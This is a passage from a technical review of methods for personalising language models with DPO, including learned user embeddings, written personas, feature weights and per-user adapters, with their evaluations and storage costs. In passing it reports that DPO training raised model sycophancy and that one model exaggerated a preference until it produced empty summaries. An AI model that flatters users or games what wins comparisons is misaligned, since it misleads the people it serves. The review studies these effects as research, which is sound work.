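| Offset, ten vectors per user | 91.0% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Offset, one vector per user | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.9% |
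| Offset, without the shared part $e_0$ | 88.9% | 92.0% | 54.8% |
| Offset, with $\alpha = 1$ | 93.5% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Mixture, $K = 5$ | 91.1% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Mixture, $K = 2$ | 72.8% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

A single vector per user worked nearly as well as ten. Removing the generic part of the loss helped the known annotators slightly, but accuracy for new annotators then fluctuated wildly during training before ending at a similar level. With $K = 2$, accuracy for the three minority annotators was close to chance on average and varied widely between them, which is odd because two shared embeddings should be enough for two opposite tastes. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement at $K = 5$ to greater flexibility, but the extra embeddings may instead have made a good solution easier to find during training.

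With 40 annotators instead of ten, accuracy for known users stayed above 91% in both designs.

Li and colleagues then had the offset version summarize 50 posts for each annotator. It wrote long summaries for the seven. For the three who preferred short summaries, it produced only the end-of-text token, so their summaries were empty.

Li and colleagues had worked out in advance that this was the ideal result. An annotator who always picks the shorter summary does so with probability 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula reaches only when the gap between the two rewards is infinite. In the exact solution behind DPO, an infinite gap outweighs any difference in the reference model's probabilities, however strong the penalty for diverging from that model, so the best possible summary is the shortest possible one. Since the training data contained no empty summaries, Li and colleagues count the empty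 output as a correct extrapolation.

This is convincing evidence that the embeddings work, because the weights and prompts were the same for all ten annotators and changing the embedding alone switched the behaviour. But nobody wants an empty summary, and the pairs showed only that these annotators preferred the shorter of two real summaries. None of the pairs included a summary that was too short. Real people are less consistent, which would keep the reward gap finite, but a model could still exaggerate a mild preference more than the person would like.

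Accuracy on preference pairs does not reveal this problem. The model ranked 94% of pairs correctly for the same three annotators who received nothing. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme case with PAL, another method that learns user embeddings. On a role-playing dataset, two versions of PAL shifted the model towards the preferred response in about 67% of pairs. But a GPT-4o judge given the simulated user's persona preferred their output to an unpersonalised model's only 28% and 33% of the time.

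The large gain over ordinary DPO also depends on the invented labels. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same Reddit summaries with the real choices of the five most active annotators. The majority's choice matched each annotator's own 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves little to personalise. Nearly all the methods they tested, with and without personalisation, performed about equally well.

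### Six profiles labelled by GPT-4

The second experiment uses P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between responses according to six written profiles. The profiles form three pairs of opposites: answers for a primary-school child or for a PhD student, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Li and colleagues treated each profile as one user with about 8,000 training comparisons. They trained P-DPO on the choices without the profile texts. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 50 new instructions, using each user's profile.

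| P-DPO's opponent | Average win rate | Range across profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model (Tulu-7B) | 89% | 60–100% |
| Ordinary DPO on all six profiles | 91% | 63–100% |
| The starting model with the true profile in its prompt | 70% | 48–90% |

P-DPO beat ordinary DPO at least as easily as it beat the model ordinary DPO started from, because the users in the dataset disagree so much. Dong and colleagues calculate that in 98% of P-SOUPS comparisons, at least 30% of the users disagree with the majority. A majority vote matches each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time, so a model trained on the pooled data has almost nothing to learn. The 91% result therefore mainly shows that P-DPO can tell six very different profiles apart when it has thousands of examples of each.

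The 70% result is more informative. Li and colleagues call the prompted model an "oracle", the best performance P-DPO could be expected to reach, yet P-DPO beat it on five of the six profiles. The exception was the profile for very informative answers, where P-DPO scored 48%. But the prompted model had not been trained on the preference pairs, so the comparison counts any benefit of that training as a benefit of the embedding. A model trained with the profiles in its prompts would have been a stronger baseline.

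### Real people's choices in PRISM

Li and colleagues' third experiment used data from real users, taken from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The dataset contains the ratings of 1,500 people, linked to pseudonymous IDs and to a survey about each person's background and wishes. Participants from 75 countries talked with various language models about topics of their choice, often controversial ones. At each turn, they rated several responses and continued with the one they liked best.

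Li and colleagues trained on 6,431 comparisons, only a handful per participant. They gave both P-DPO and ordinary DPO the participants' survey text, so the learned embedding was the only difference. GPT-4o simulated each participant and chose between the two models' responses.

P-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 49 of 76 conversation turns (64%) with personal offsets, 47 (62%) with a mixture of 10 embeddings and 50 (66%) with a mixture of 100. The turns came from 20 people. Li and colleagues conclude that the mixture suits large groups of users best, but the larger mixture won only one more turn than the offsets, and the smaller mixture won two fewer than the offsets.

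Sampling error alone is about 11 points in either direction, and more if turns by the same person tend to have the same outcome. Counting ties as wins also raises the win rate. At 62%, P-DPO won or tied 47 turns and lost 29. If 18 of those 47 were ties, each model won 29 turns.

Ten of the 20 test users were also new to the model. For them, P-DPO had only the generic embedding and the survey text, and ordinary DPO had the same text. Any advantage P-DPO had with them can't come from an embedding learned from their own choices. The published win rates combine the new users with the other ten.

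Li and colleagues also trained a version without any user text. It scored 51% on the same 76 turns, which is no evidence of an advantage when ties count as wins. It scored 65% on a larger random sample of 70 users and 256 turns. The larger sample is more reliable, but the 14-point difference for the same method shows that the smaller sample can't establish much.

The judge is another source of doubt. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play PRISM participants and rank four models from transcripts of the participants' real conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the first transcript best 34% of the time and the last 15% of the time, although the order was random.

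Averaged over everyone, GPT-4o's results were close to the human ones, but it reversed the order of the two best models, P-DPO and ordinary DPO. The judge in Li and colleagues' test had more information, including the participant's feedback and ratings from other turns, and may have done better. Even so, a simulated judge is least reliable when two models are close.

### The same people choose for themselves

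*PRISM-X* also provides the best human test of P-DPO so far. In 2025, two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants. Each talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which: an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's choices, the model after P-DPO with the participant's own embedding, and a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. P-DPO used a mixture of ten embeddings and no user text. Liu Leqi, a co-author of the original P-DPO paper, also worked on *PRISM-X*.

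| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating out of 100, relative to the unmodified model | Weekly price people would pay, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ordinary DPO produces three quarters of P-DPO's gain in ratings, and the personal embedding adds the rest, about 1.5 points out of 100. That difference in ratings is statistically significant. The difference in first choices narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple tests, and the rankings people gave after full conversations show no clear difference. P-DPO would beat ordinary DPO head-to-head about 53% of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the first choices. This is well below the 62% to 66% in the simulated test,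 though the two experiments differ in more than the judge.

Kirk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gap. People may share most of their preferences about chatbots, or ordinary DPO may already personalise a little because the prompt carries information about the user. For example, if people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, pooled training can learn to give it whenever religion comes up. Learning each embedding from a small number of two-year-old choices may also have limited what P-DPO could add.

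The two DPO-trained models beat the unmodified model partly because their responses were longer. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model, and every extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, P-DPO kept a significant lead over the unmodified model, while ordinary DPO's lead shrank more. This is some evidence that the embeddings capture more than a preference for long answers.

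Both kinds of DPO also raised the model's sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rated sycophantic responses higher. As with the empty summaries, though to a lesser degree, training strengthened a quality that won comparisons, whether or not more of it was good for the user.

### What happens to a new user

P-DPO has no personal embedding for someone who joins after training. It instead uses the generic embedding $e_0$, together with any text the person supplies. Without text, they get roughly what ordinary DPO would give them. In the summarisation test, accuracy for these users was 55%, compared with 91% for the annotators in the training data.

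To give a new user their own embedding, a developer would have to collect comparisons from them and fit the embedding, either with everything else frozen or by retraining the whole system. Li and colleagues tested only the generic embedding for new users. With personal offsets, the developer would be fitting tens of thousands of numbers to perhaps ten choices, and the result would probably match those choices without predicting the next one. With a mixture, the developer would fit only $K$ weights.

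*Premier* (2026) applies this idea to image generation. It represents a new user as a blend of the users in the training data and fits only the proportions, because an embedding fitted from scratch to a few examples is unstable. Fitting from scratch works well once a user has supplied many examples.

Related methods mix shared reward functions instead of shared embeddings. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs ten responses from a new user. Human evaluators preferred the method's output to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Adding new users to a mixture therefore looks practical, as long as their tastes resemble some blend of those already in it.

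Borrowing the preferences of a similar user seems to work less well. Dong and colleagues gave each new user the reward model of the existing user whose choices were most like theirs, and this was only slightly more accurate than using one reward model for everyone.

### Later findings about learned embeddings

When users disagree and have supplied enough data, learned embeddings predict their choices well. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The most accurate was a reward model that uses Li and colleagues' embeddings and two-part loss. It was up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each user, probably because it also learns from what users have in common.

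Sharing weights works less well for unusual users. One simulated user in the comparison agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model captured this user's preferences, but the model with shared weights captured them only partly.

Another approach, variational preference learning (VPL), avoids the new-user problem by training an encoder, a network that calculates a vector from a person's comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this vector can end up carrying no information. The reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone, and a penalty in the loss pulls every user's vector towards the same standard distribution. Training can then produce an encoder that gives everyone the same output.

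Kim and Kim detected the problem by reversing every choice in a user's history. A working encoder should give this opposite user a very different vector, but the failed one gave both users the same vector. On a dataset with four types of simulated user, VPL failed in every setting they tried, and its 57% accuracy matched that of a reward model with no user information. Their solution trains the encoder to reverse the vector's direction when the choices are reversed, and makes two other changes to the model. Together, these changes raised accuracy to about 62%.

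P-DPO has no encoder and no such penalty, so it may not fail in this way. But its shared weights could still capture most of what predicts people's choices. The embeddings would then add little, which would fit the small gap in *PRISM-X*. One could test this by showing people responses generated with another user's embedding and checking whether they like them less than responses generated with their own.

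A learned embedding also works only with the model it was trained for, because its numbers have meaning only in relation to that model's weights. Chen and colleagues point out that moving it to another model usually takes further training. A developer who replaces the model therefore usually has to retrain every user's embedding, whereas a written description can go straight into the new model's prompt.

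## How can DPO be conditioned on a written description of the user?

A written description can replace a learned embedding, so that a new user needs only a few words of text. The system puts the description in the prompt, and DPO trains a single model, shared by all users, to respond to it. The loss is the first half of P-DPO's, with the text in place of the learned vectors. However, preference datasets rarely include descriptions of the people who made the choices.

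### Guessing who would prefer each response

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, add user descriptions to ordinary preference pairs. In the first step, persona inference, a language model reads a prompt and both responses and writes one sentence about a person who would prefer the chosen response. Swapping the responses produces a second persona, for someone who would prefer the rejected one. In the second step, persona tailoring, the researchers train a smaller model on prompts with personas attached.

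One example is a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. The chosen response is short and direct, while the rejected one also covers packaging. Persona inference might produce "The user values simplicity and prefers direct answers" for the chosen response and "The user is practical and prefers answers that cover logistics" for the rejected one.

For tailoring, the model receives the question together with the first persona. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to write the short answer, and DPO then makes that answer more likely relative to the long one about packaging. The reference model also receives the persona, so the right choice again starts with a probability of 50% in the DPO formula. With the experiments' value of $\beta = 0.1$, that probability reaches two thirds once training has raised the odds of the short answer over the long one by a factor of 1,024. Because this factor applies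 to whole responses, making each token of a 100-token response about 7% more likely is enough to reach it.

Balepur and colleagues do not use the second persona in training, because a practical person might prefer the packaging answer to the short one and still be better off with a third answer that nobody wrote. When they tried training on rejected responses and the matching personas, DPO's combined score for personalisation and quality usually fell below the baseline's. Instead, they use these personas to test whether a model that has learned to follow other descriptions can also serve less common tastes.

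In this design, each pair appears with one persona and one winner, so a model could lower the loss by learning what annotators generally like and ignoring the persona. Only the variety across pairs discourages this, since a short answer wins in some and a detailed one in others.

Llama-3.1-405B generated the personas. When GPT-4o was given a persona and picked the response that such a person would prefer, it chose the intended one 91% of the time. Three PhD students found the personas for rejected responses plausible but applicable to fewer people. These checks show that a persona can explain a choice, but not that it describes the annotator, because the data contain no information about the annotators.

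The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2,449 question-and-answer pairs, 1,059 pairs from conversations with an assistant and 328 pairs of memory aids for vocabulary. The strongest baseline was the same model after ordinary DPO, with the same persona in its prompt. On average across the tests, a judge model rated the tailored model's response as better personalised than the baseline's in 46% of comparisons and worse in 27%. For general quality, the figures were 39% and 32%.

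For the assistant conversations, training on personas gave a small lead in personalisation when the personas suited the chosen responses (41% to 34%) and a large one when they suited the rejected responses (56% to 23%). Ordinary DPO already serves common tastes fairly well, so training on personas helps most with uncommon ones. Balepur and colleagues also report a lead of 72% to 10%, but the baseline in that comparison received no persona. The judge is only a rough guide because it agreed with two of the researchers 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

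Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated the responses to them. On the question-and-answer prompts, the tailored model's responses were significantly better personalised and answered the questions equally well. On the conversational prompts, the improvement was minor. The tailored model could follow a persona too readily, producing off-topic, biased or inaccurate text when the persona was irrelevant or malicious.

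### Training a model to write the description

Persona tailoring requires the user to supply a suitable description. Chen and colleagues' method, POPI, writes one from evidence such as a few of the user's past choices. One model summarizes the evidence, and a second model responds with that summary in its prompt. All users share both models, so POPI requires no training for individual users.

The same DPO loss trains both models. The responding model is trained on it as in ordinary DPO. The summariser needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the summariser's weights. The summariser samples eight summaries for each user, and a summary gets a higher reward when the DPO loss on one of the user's preference pairs is lower. Training makes summaries more likely if their reward is above the average of the eight.

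During this stage the responding model is frozen and identical to the reference model, but only the responding model receives the summary. A summary gets a higher reward when it shifts the responding model towards the response the user preferred. If both models received the summary, the ratio $\rho$ of their probabilities would equal 1 for every response, and every summary would get the same reward. An optional second stage trains the responding model with DPO.

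Chen and colleagues tested POPI on simulated users from three datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama in both roles. ELIX contains explanations for people at five levels of education, Review contains media reviews that differ in sentiment and length, and Roleplay uses detailed invented characters. POPI received four past choices per user as evidence, or eight for Roleplay. GPT-4o, which was given each user's true persona, compared POPI's responses with those of the unpersonalised model.

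| What the responding model receives | Extra tokens (ELIX) | Win rate, ELIX | Win rate, Review | Win rate, Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, raw choices | 3,175 | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Frozen model, untrained summary | 536 | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| Frozen model, POPI summary | 53 | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| DPO-trained model, raw choices | 3,175 | 56% | 90% | 39% |
| DPO-trained model, untrained summary | 536 | 40% | 65% | 53% |
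| DPO-trained model, POPI summary | 53 | 64% | 88% | 70% |

When the responding model was frozen, the trained summaries beat both alternatives on every dataset. An untrained summariser that wrote similarly short summaries reached only 48% on ELIX, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement. Training also changed the content of the summaries. One for a child mentioned "child-centric language and simple definitions", while one for an expert mentioned technical accuracy and jargon. ELIX users differ only in their level of education, so 50 tokens are easily enough to describe them. Roleplay's characters are more complex, and the summaries helped much less there until the responding model was trained as well.

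Other models can also use a written summary. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models without further training, and the average win rate against responses with no personalisation was 71% on ELIX and 80% on Review. On Roleplay the average was only 53%, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 it was 38%, so the summary made that model's responses worse.

Whether the summaries work with other models also depends on keeping the responding model fixed while the summariser learns. In a test with a smaller Llama, the researchers alternated between training the summariser and training the responding model. The summaries grew from about 220 to 2,050 tokens, and their win rate with a frozen model fell from 53% to 17%. They had become useful mainly to the model that trained alongside the summariser.

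### Named features with a weight for each user

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes users by features instead of sentences. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking the response they like best from three or four for each question. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, but not the users' choices, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small language model then scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5.

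All that remains is to fit 20 weights per user. The reward for a response is the weighted sum of its feature scores:

$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda_1^{u}\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_{20}^{u}\phi_{20}(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the score on the first feature and $\lambda_1^{u}$ is user $u$'s weight for it. Suppose someone has a weight of 1 for humour, −0.5 for detail and 0 for everything else. A response with a humour score of 4 and a detail score of 2 gets a reward of 3, and one with the scores reversed gets 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this person picks the first response with 95% probability. With more than two options, the formula's denominator still has one term per option.

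Having so few weights limits overfitting. The researchers tested the method on DnD, in which ten fantasy characters choose between actions, and ELIP, in which eight simulated users choose between explanations. GPT-4o made all the choices. After 64 training questions on DnD, the feature model predicted 69% of new choices correctly. A fully trained reward model got 96% of its training questions right but only 64% of the new ones. On ELIP, the feature model was right 75% of the time, and its accuracy held up with as few as 16 questions. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training full reward models took 50 minutes on a high-end graphics chip.

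FaST still trains a language model for every user. In each of several rounds, it samples responses, ranks them by the user's reward and fine-tunes the model on the ranking. Thonet and colleagues say this is good for privacy because the training can happen on the user's own device. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, generate several responses and show the one with the highest reward, which requires only the 20 weights.

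| Method | Gain on a five-point personalisation scale | Win rate against the unpersonalised model |
|---|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, with reasoning about the user | 0.33 | 75% |
| DPO on the user's choices | 0.43 | 75% |
| FaST, picking the best of several responses | 0.22 | 64% |
| FaST, fine-tuning with DPO on ranked samples | 0.45 | 78% |
| FaST, fine-tuning on the best samples | 0.51 | 77% |
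| GPT-4o with the user's true profile | 0.82 | 95% |

FaST loses more than half of its gain without the per-user fine-tuning. DPO on one user's choices does nearly as well as FaST, which supports the suspicion that DPO did poorly in the PAS experiments because of how it was set up. GPT-4o with a written profile did best by far, but it is a much stronger model than the 3-billion-parameter Llama behind the other rows, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead came from the profile.

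### Where the pairs come from

Few people rank enough responses to train a model, so researchers also construct preference pairs. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) built about 1,000 pairs for each of 400 people who had reviewed books on Amazon. GPT-4o read each person's reviews and judged whether that person would support, oppose or be neutral towards 150 statements about values, for example that success depends more on luck than on hard work. Classifiers estimated each person's personality traits, and their age and gender if these were missing.

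GPT-4o also wrote three pairs of scenarios for each statement. In each pair, one scenario fit the statement and the other contradicted it. The preferred response was the fitting scenario if the profile indicated that the person supported the statement, and the contradicting one if they opposed it. The researchers added pairs about favourite genres and personality, then used DPO to train one shared model to rewrite book descriptions for the reader described in its prompt.

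These pairs contain no information about the user beyond the profile. They can teach a model how to act on a profile, but if the profile is wrong, the labels are wrong in the same way.

GPT-4o compared GRAVITY's results with the original descriptions and seven other methods. It ranked GRAVITY first 26.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for DPO trained on simpler pairs based only on age, gender and location. In a study with 120 people from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, 61% of rankings put GRAVITY first, 31% a pipeline of prompts and 8% the original description. Participants preferred GRAVITY to the original 87% of the time, but they also preferred the pipeline to the original 79% of the time. The human study did not include the simpler DPO method, so it can't show whether the richer profiles made better training pairs.

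Forum posts offer another source, because many people respond to the same post. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, used them to build AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. (A different team developed P-DPO.) A language model scored the responses on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness and approach to conflict. The researchers paired responses with contrasting scores and marked one in each pair as preferred.

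They then constructed a matching user, whose history consists of 16 forum comments that resemble the preferred response and 16 pairs that differ in a similar way. A language model wrote a description of this user by comparing the two responses. The model being trained therefore learns from real text, but from choices that nobody made.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to use this information, either directly or after converting it into a list of preferences on the 90 dimensions. Using the information directly, the model ranked 91% of test pairs correctly from the written description but only 58% to 60% from past comments or choices. The researchers conclude that behaviour is harder to interpret. But the description comes from comparing the same two responses the model has to rank, so it partly reveals the answer. The lower figures are a better guide to what a model can infer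 from a real history, and they are still above the roughly 50% that untrained models scored with the same histories.

To test how much the trained models rely on the user information, Li and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in both the user's history and the test pair, which reversed the correct ranking. The trained models changed their ranking in 37% to 61% of cases, compared with 3% to 15% for untrained ones. The trained models clearly use the information, but they often keep their original ranking when the user's preference is reversed.

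### When lower loss means worse personalisation

Another way to make pairs is to treat something the user wrote as the preferred response and a model's attempt at the same task as the rejected one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, using the 50 most active users in each of four datasets. They started from a Llama-2-7B model they had fine-tuned on the users' writing. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure the word overlap between the model's text and what the user wrote.

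| Task | Before DPO | DPO with randomly sampled rejected responses | DPO with selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.264 |
| Book reviews | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.386 |

On three of the four tasks, DPO made the model worse at writing like its users. Jin and colleagues use the term "personalization divergence" for cases where the preference loss improves while the personalised text gets worse. The loss depends only on how far apart the model pushes two responses, so it can drop for reasons that don't help the user. For example, the model may learn to tell human writing from machine writing instead of one person's style from another's. In line with this, DPO's score on book reviews rose to 0.360 when the rejected responses were reviews by other people.

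To choose better pairs, the researchers estimate how one DPO step changes the expected quality of the output:

$$\text{change in quality} \approx C\beta\,(1-p)\,(q_w - q_l)$$

The numbers $q_w$ and $q_l$ measure how well the preferred and rejected responses suit the user. $p$ is the probability that the DPO formula already gives to the right ranking, and $C$ is a positive constant. If a system picks pairs by the model's own probabilities, the "preferred" response may suit the user less than the rejected one. Then $q_w - q_l$ is negative, and a step that lowers the loss also lowers the quality.

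The method samples ten responses, scores each by its overlap with the user's text and trains on the pair with the largest estimated improvement. This estimate is the pair's quality gap multiplied by the probability that the model ranks the pair incorrectly. If the gap is 0.4 and the model already ranks the pair correctly with 90% probability, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. If the gap is 0.2 and that probability is 40%, the estimate is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, so the method chooses the second pair over the first.

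The selected pairs did better on all four tasks, but word overlap was used both to choose the pairs and to score the results, which favours the method. The formula also doesn't explain why ordinary DPO failed. The preferred response there was the user's own text, which matches itself perfectly, so $q_w - q_l$ was positive and the formula predicts an improvement. The approximation must leave out the cause, which may be that the user's text was unlike anything the model would have written. The derivation assumes that both responses come from the model.

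### Stereotypes and tastes without words

Inferring a persona from little evidence risks stereotyping. Balepur and colleagues point out that someone might prefer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" as a dinner suggestion because they like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity. The model that writes the persona has to pick one. They told it to describe broad traits, and they saw no personas that mentioned protected attributes such as race. A wrong guess also does less harm in their method because the inferred personas are used only for training, and users can later describe themselves.

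The risk is greater in GRAVITY, which assigns beliefs to real people based on their book reviews. Its study with 120 participants doesn't test those guesses, since the researchers collected the participants' values and traits directly. AlignX could teach stereotypes through the user descriptions that a model writes for it. One description, written to fit a blunt response to a worried parent, portrays a young executive who is disagreeable and dislikes emotions. If the model tends to invent certain links between age or occupation and taste, those links become part of the training data across a million examples. Human reviewers gave 500 of these descriptions an average of 8.8 out of 10 for qualities that included bias and safety, but checking descriptions one at a time is a poor way to find a pattern across the whole set.

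The other objection is that people can't put all their tastes into words. Thonet and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from choices, and FaST spares users from having to describe themselves. But it still can't represent a taste that none of its 20 features captures. Summaries lose information too. With mixed types of evidence on AlignX, a model that Chen and colleagues trained on the raw evidence ranked 74.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for one trained on POPI's summaries.

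Most of these benchmarks can't measure how much a written description leaves out about a user, because the simulated users in ELIX, Review, Roleplay, DnD and ELIP all began as written profiles that a description can fully capture. Real people may be harder to describe, and in *PRISM-X* the model with a description in its prompt came last.

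## Why does training something for every user scale poorly?

A developer who trains one model for everyone pays for training once, so the cost per user falls as more people join. Training something for each person adds a cost with every new user. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) object to per-user training on these grounds in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*.

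Subscription income rises in proportion to the number of users, so costs that rise the same way are a problem only if the cost per user is too high. "Scales poorly" also covers several different demands: storage, training time, the data each person must supply, running many variants at once, refitting them when the developer replaces the base model, and testing each one for safety. A method can do well on some of these and poorly on others.

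### OPPU: a private adapter for each person

The clearest example is One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of methods that includes LoRA. OPPU first trains Llama-2-7B on a task, such as choosing one of 15 tags for a film, with data from other users. It then freezes that model and trains a new LoRA adapter on one person's history to make the tags that person chose more likely. If the history doesn't match the task, the adapter learns to predict the next token in the person's writing. OPPU doesn't use preference pairs, but an adapter of the same shape trained with DPO would take up as much space.

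Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on seven tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark, using about 100 people with the longest histories for each task. On film tagging, OPPU's private adapter raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Retrieving four relevant items from the person's history and putting them in the prompt reached 62.2% without any per-user training, and combining retrieval with the adapter reached 64.5%. Retrieval alone beat the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks. Adding the adapter to retrieval improved results on all seven, though on news headlines the word-overlap score rose only from 0.198 to 0.199.

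The adapter was most useful when nothing in the history resembled the new question. When the history contained only the 100 least similar items, retrieval did slightly worse than no personalisation at predicting which paper a researcher would cite (62.6% against 65.9%), while the adapter stayed at 68.3%.

### Storage

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, calculate the storage for $N$ users as

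$$S(N) = 2\,(P_{\text{shared}} + N \cdot P_{\text{user}}) \text{ bytes}$$

$P_{\text{shared}}$ is the number of extra parameters that all users share, and $P_{\text{user}}$ is the number the system keeps for each person. Each parameter takes two bytes. The formula leaves out the base model, which every method needs.

In the OPPU setup, $P_{\text{shared}}$ is 6.29 million parameters and $P_{\text{user}}$ is 4.19 million. The per-user count matches a rank-8 adapter on two weight matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers: $32 \times 2 \times 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 4{,}194{,}304$. At two bytes per parameter, that is 8.4 MB per person and 8.6 GB for 1,024 people, less than the roughly 14 GB the base model takes up.

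The table uses the same two bytes per number for other methods and leaves out the shared parameters. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB).

| Stored for each user | Numbers | Size | A million users | A billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO mixture weights, $K = 10$ | 10 | 20 bytes | 20 MB | 20 GB |
| FaST feature weights | 20 | 40 bytes | 40 MB | 40 GB |
| PAS steering vectors, 24 heads | 3,072 | 6 kB | 6 GB | 6 TB |
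| P-DPO embedding, ten vectors | 40,960 | 82 kB | 82 GB | 82 TB |
| OPPU adapter | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB | 8.4 PB |
| Full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14 PB | 14,000 PB |

The FaST row covers only the reward model, not the fine-tuned language model behind FaST's best results.

A million OPPU adapters would fit on one 20 TB hard disk, and a billion would need about 420 such disks, not counting backups. A company with a billion users could afford that, and the storage needed for probes and embeddings is trivial.

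OPPU's adapters are small, however. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026), which describes a system for training and running adapters, lists a rank-16 adapter of 1.7 GB for a 30-billion-parameter model. The model is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and adapting each of them makes the adapter larger. A billion adapters of that size would take 1,700 PB, so storage becomes a constraint for large adapters on large models.

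### Training time

LoRA reduces storage far more than it reduces computing. The adapter may be tiny, but training it still requires running the whole model forwards and then working backwards through it. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training GPT-2, a small and old model, to continue film reviews in a positive, negative or neutral tone. Ordinary DPO took 0.50 hours per preference, and DPO with LoRA took 0.47 hours, or 6% less.

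At that rate, training for a million users would take 470,000 hours. That figure is a poor guide to the actual training time. The experiment used 50,000 training pairs per preference, hundreds of times more than a person is likely to provide, and training on fewer pairs is much faster. But it also used GPT-2, and modern models would take longer to train. The comparison between DPO with and without LoRA is more useful, because it shows that a small adapter doesn't necessarily take little compute to train.

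Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this training time by leaving the language model out of the per-user training. They first train a shared encoder that compresses a response into 32 numbers, and a component that lets the language model write from such numbers. For each new preference, they use DPO to train only a copy of the small encoder, which took 0.08 hours. The shared stage took about three hours, so the method saves time overall from the eighth preference onwards. The results were about as good as those of DPO with LoRA.

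PAS also avoids backpropagation through the model, so computing is unlikely to be its main limit. But FaST fine-tunes a language model for each user. Thonet and colleagues suggest doing this on the user's own device. The developer's computing costs then wouldn't rise with each new user, but the model would have to be small enough to train on a phone or laptop.

### What each person has to supply

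PAS requires each user to spend 10 to 20 minutes answering a questionnaire. For a million users, that is about 250,000 hours to produce 6 GB of steering vectors. Faster chips don't shorten the questionnaire, and many users would probably never finish it, so the main limit on probes trained on questionnaires is likely to be users' patience.

FaST uses a short questionnaire because of the same constraint, as Thonet and colleagues consider it impractical to ask every user to judge many responses.

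OPPU learns from what people have already done, so it needs no questionnaire, but it does need enough history from each person. Even among the active users in Tan and colleagues' tests, the average history in film tagging was only 56 films, or about 5,000 tokens, so the adapter has roughly 800 parameters for each token of history. OPPU also helped people with shorter histories, but its advantage when combined with retrieval grew with the length of the history.

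Sui and colleagues limited the history more strictly in a test on sorting news articles into categories. Without personalisation, accuracy was 78.3%. OPPU reached 79.3% with one past example per user and 80.1% with the full history, which averaged 220 examples. An adapter takes up the same space whether its owner has one example or thousands, so a developer could save a lot of storage by training adapters only for frequent users.

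### Running many adapters at once

A language model server normally handles many users' requests in a batch. It reads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to every request, which is much more efficient than handling the requests one by one. If each user had a full set of personal weights, the server would lose this efficiency because it would have to read a separate set for each user.

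With LoRA, the server can keep most of it. For an input $h$ from user $u$, an adapted layer computes

$$W h + B_u A_u h$$

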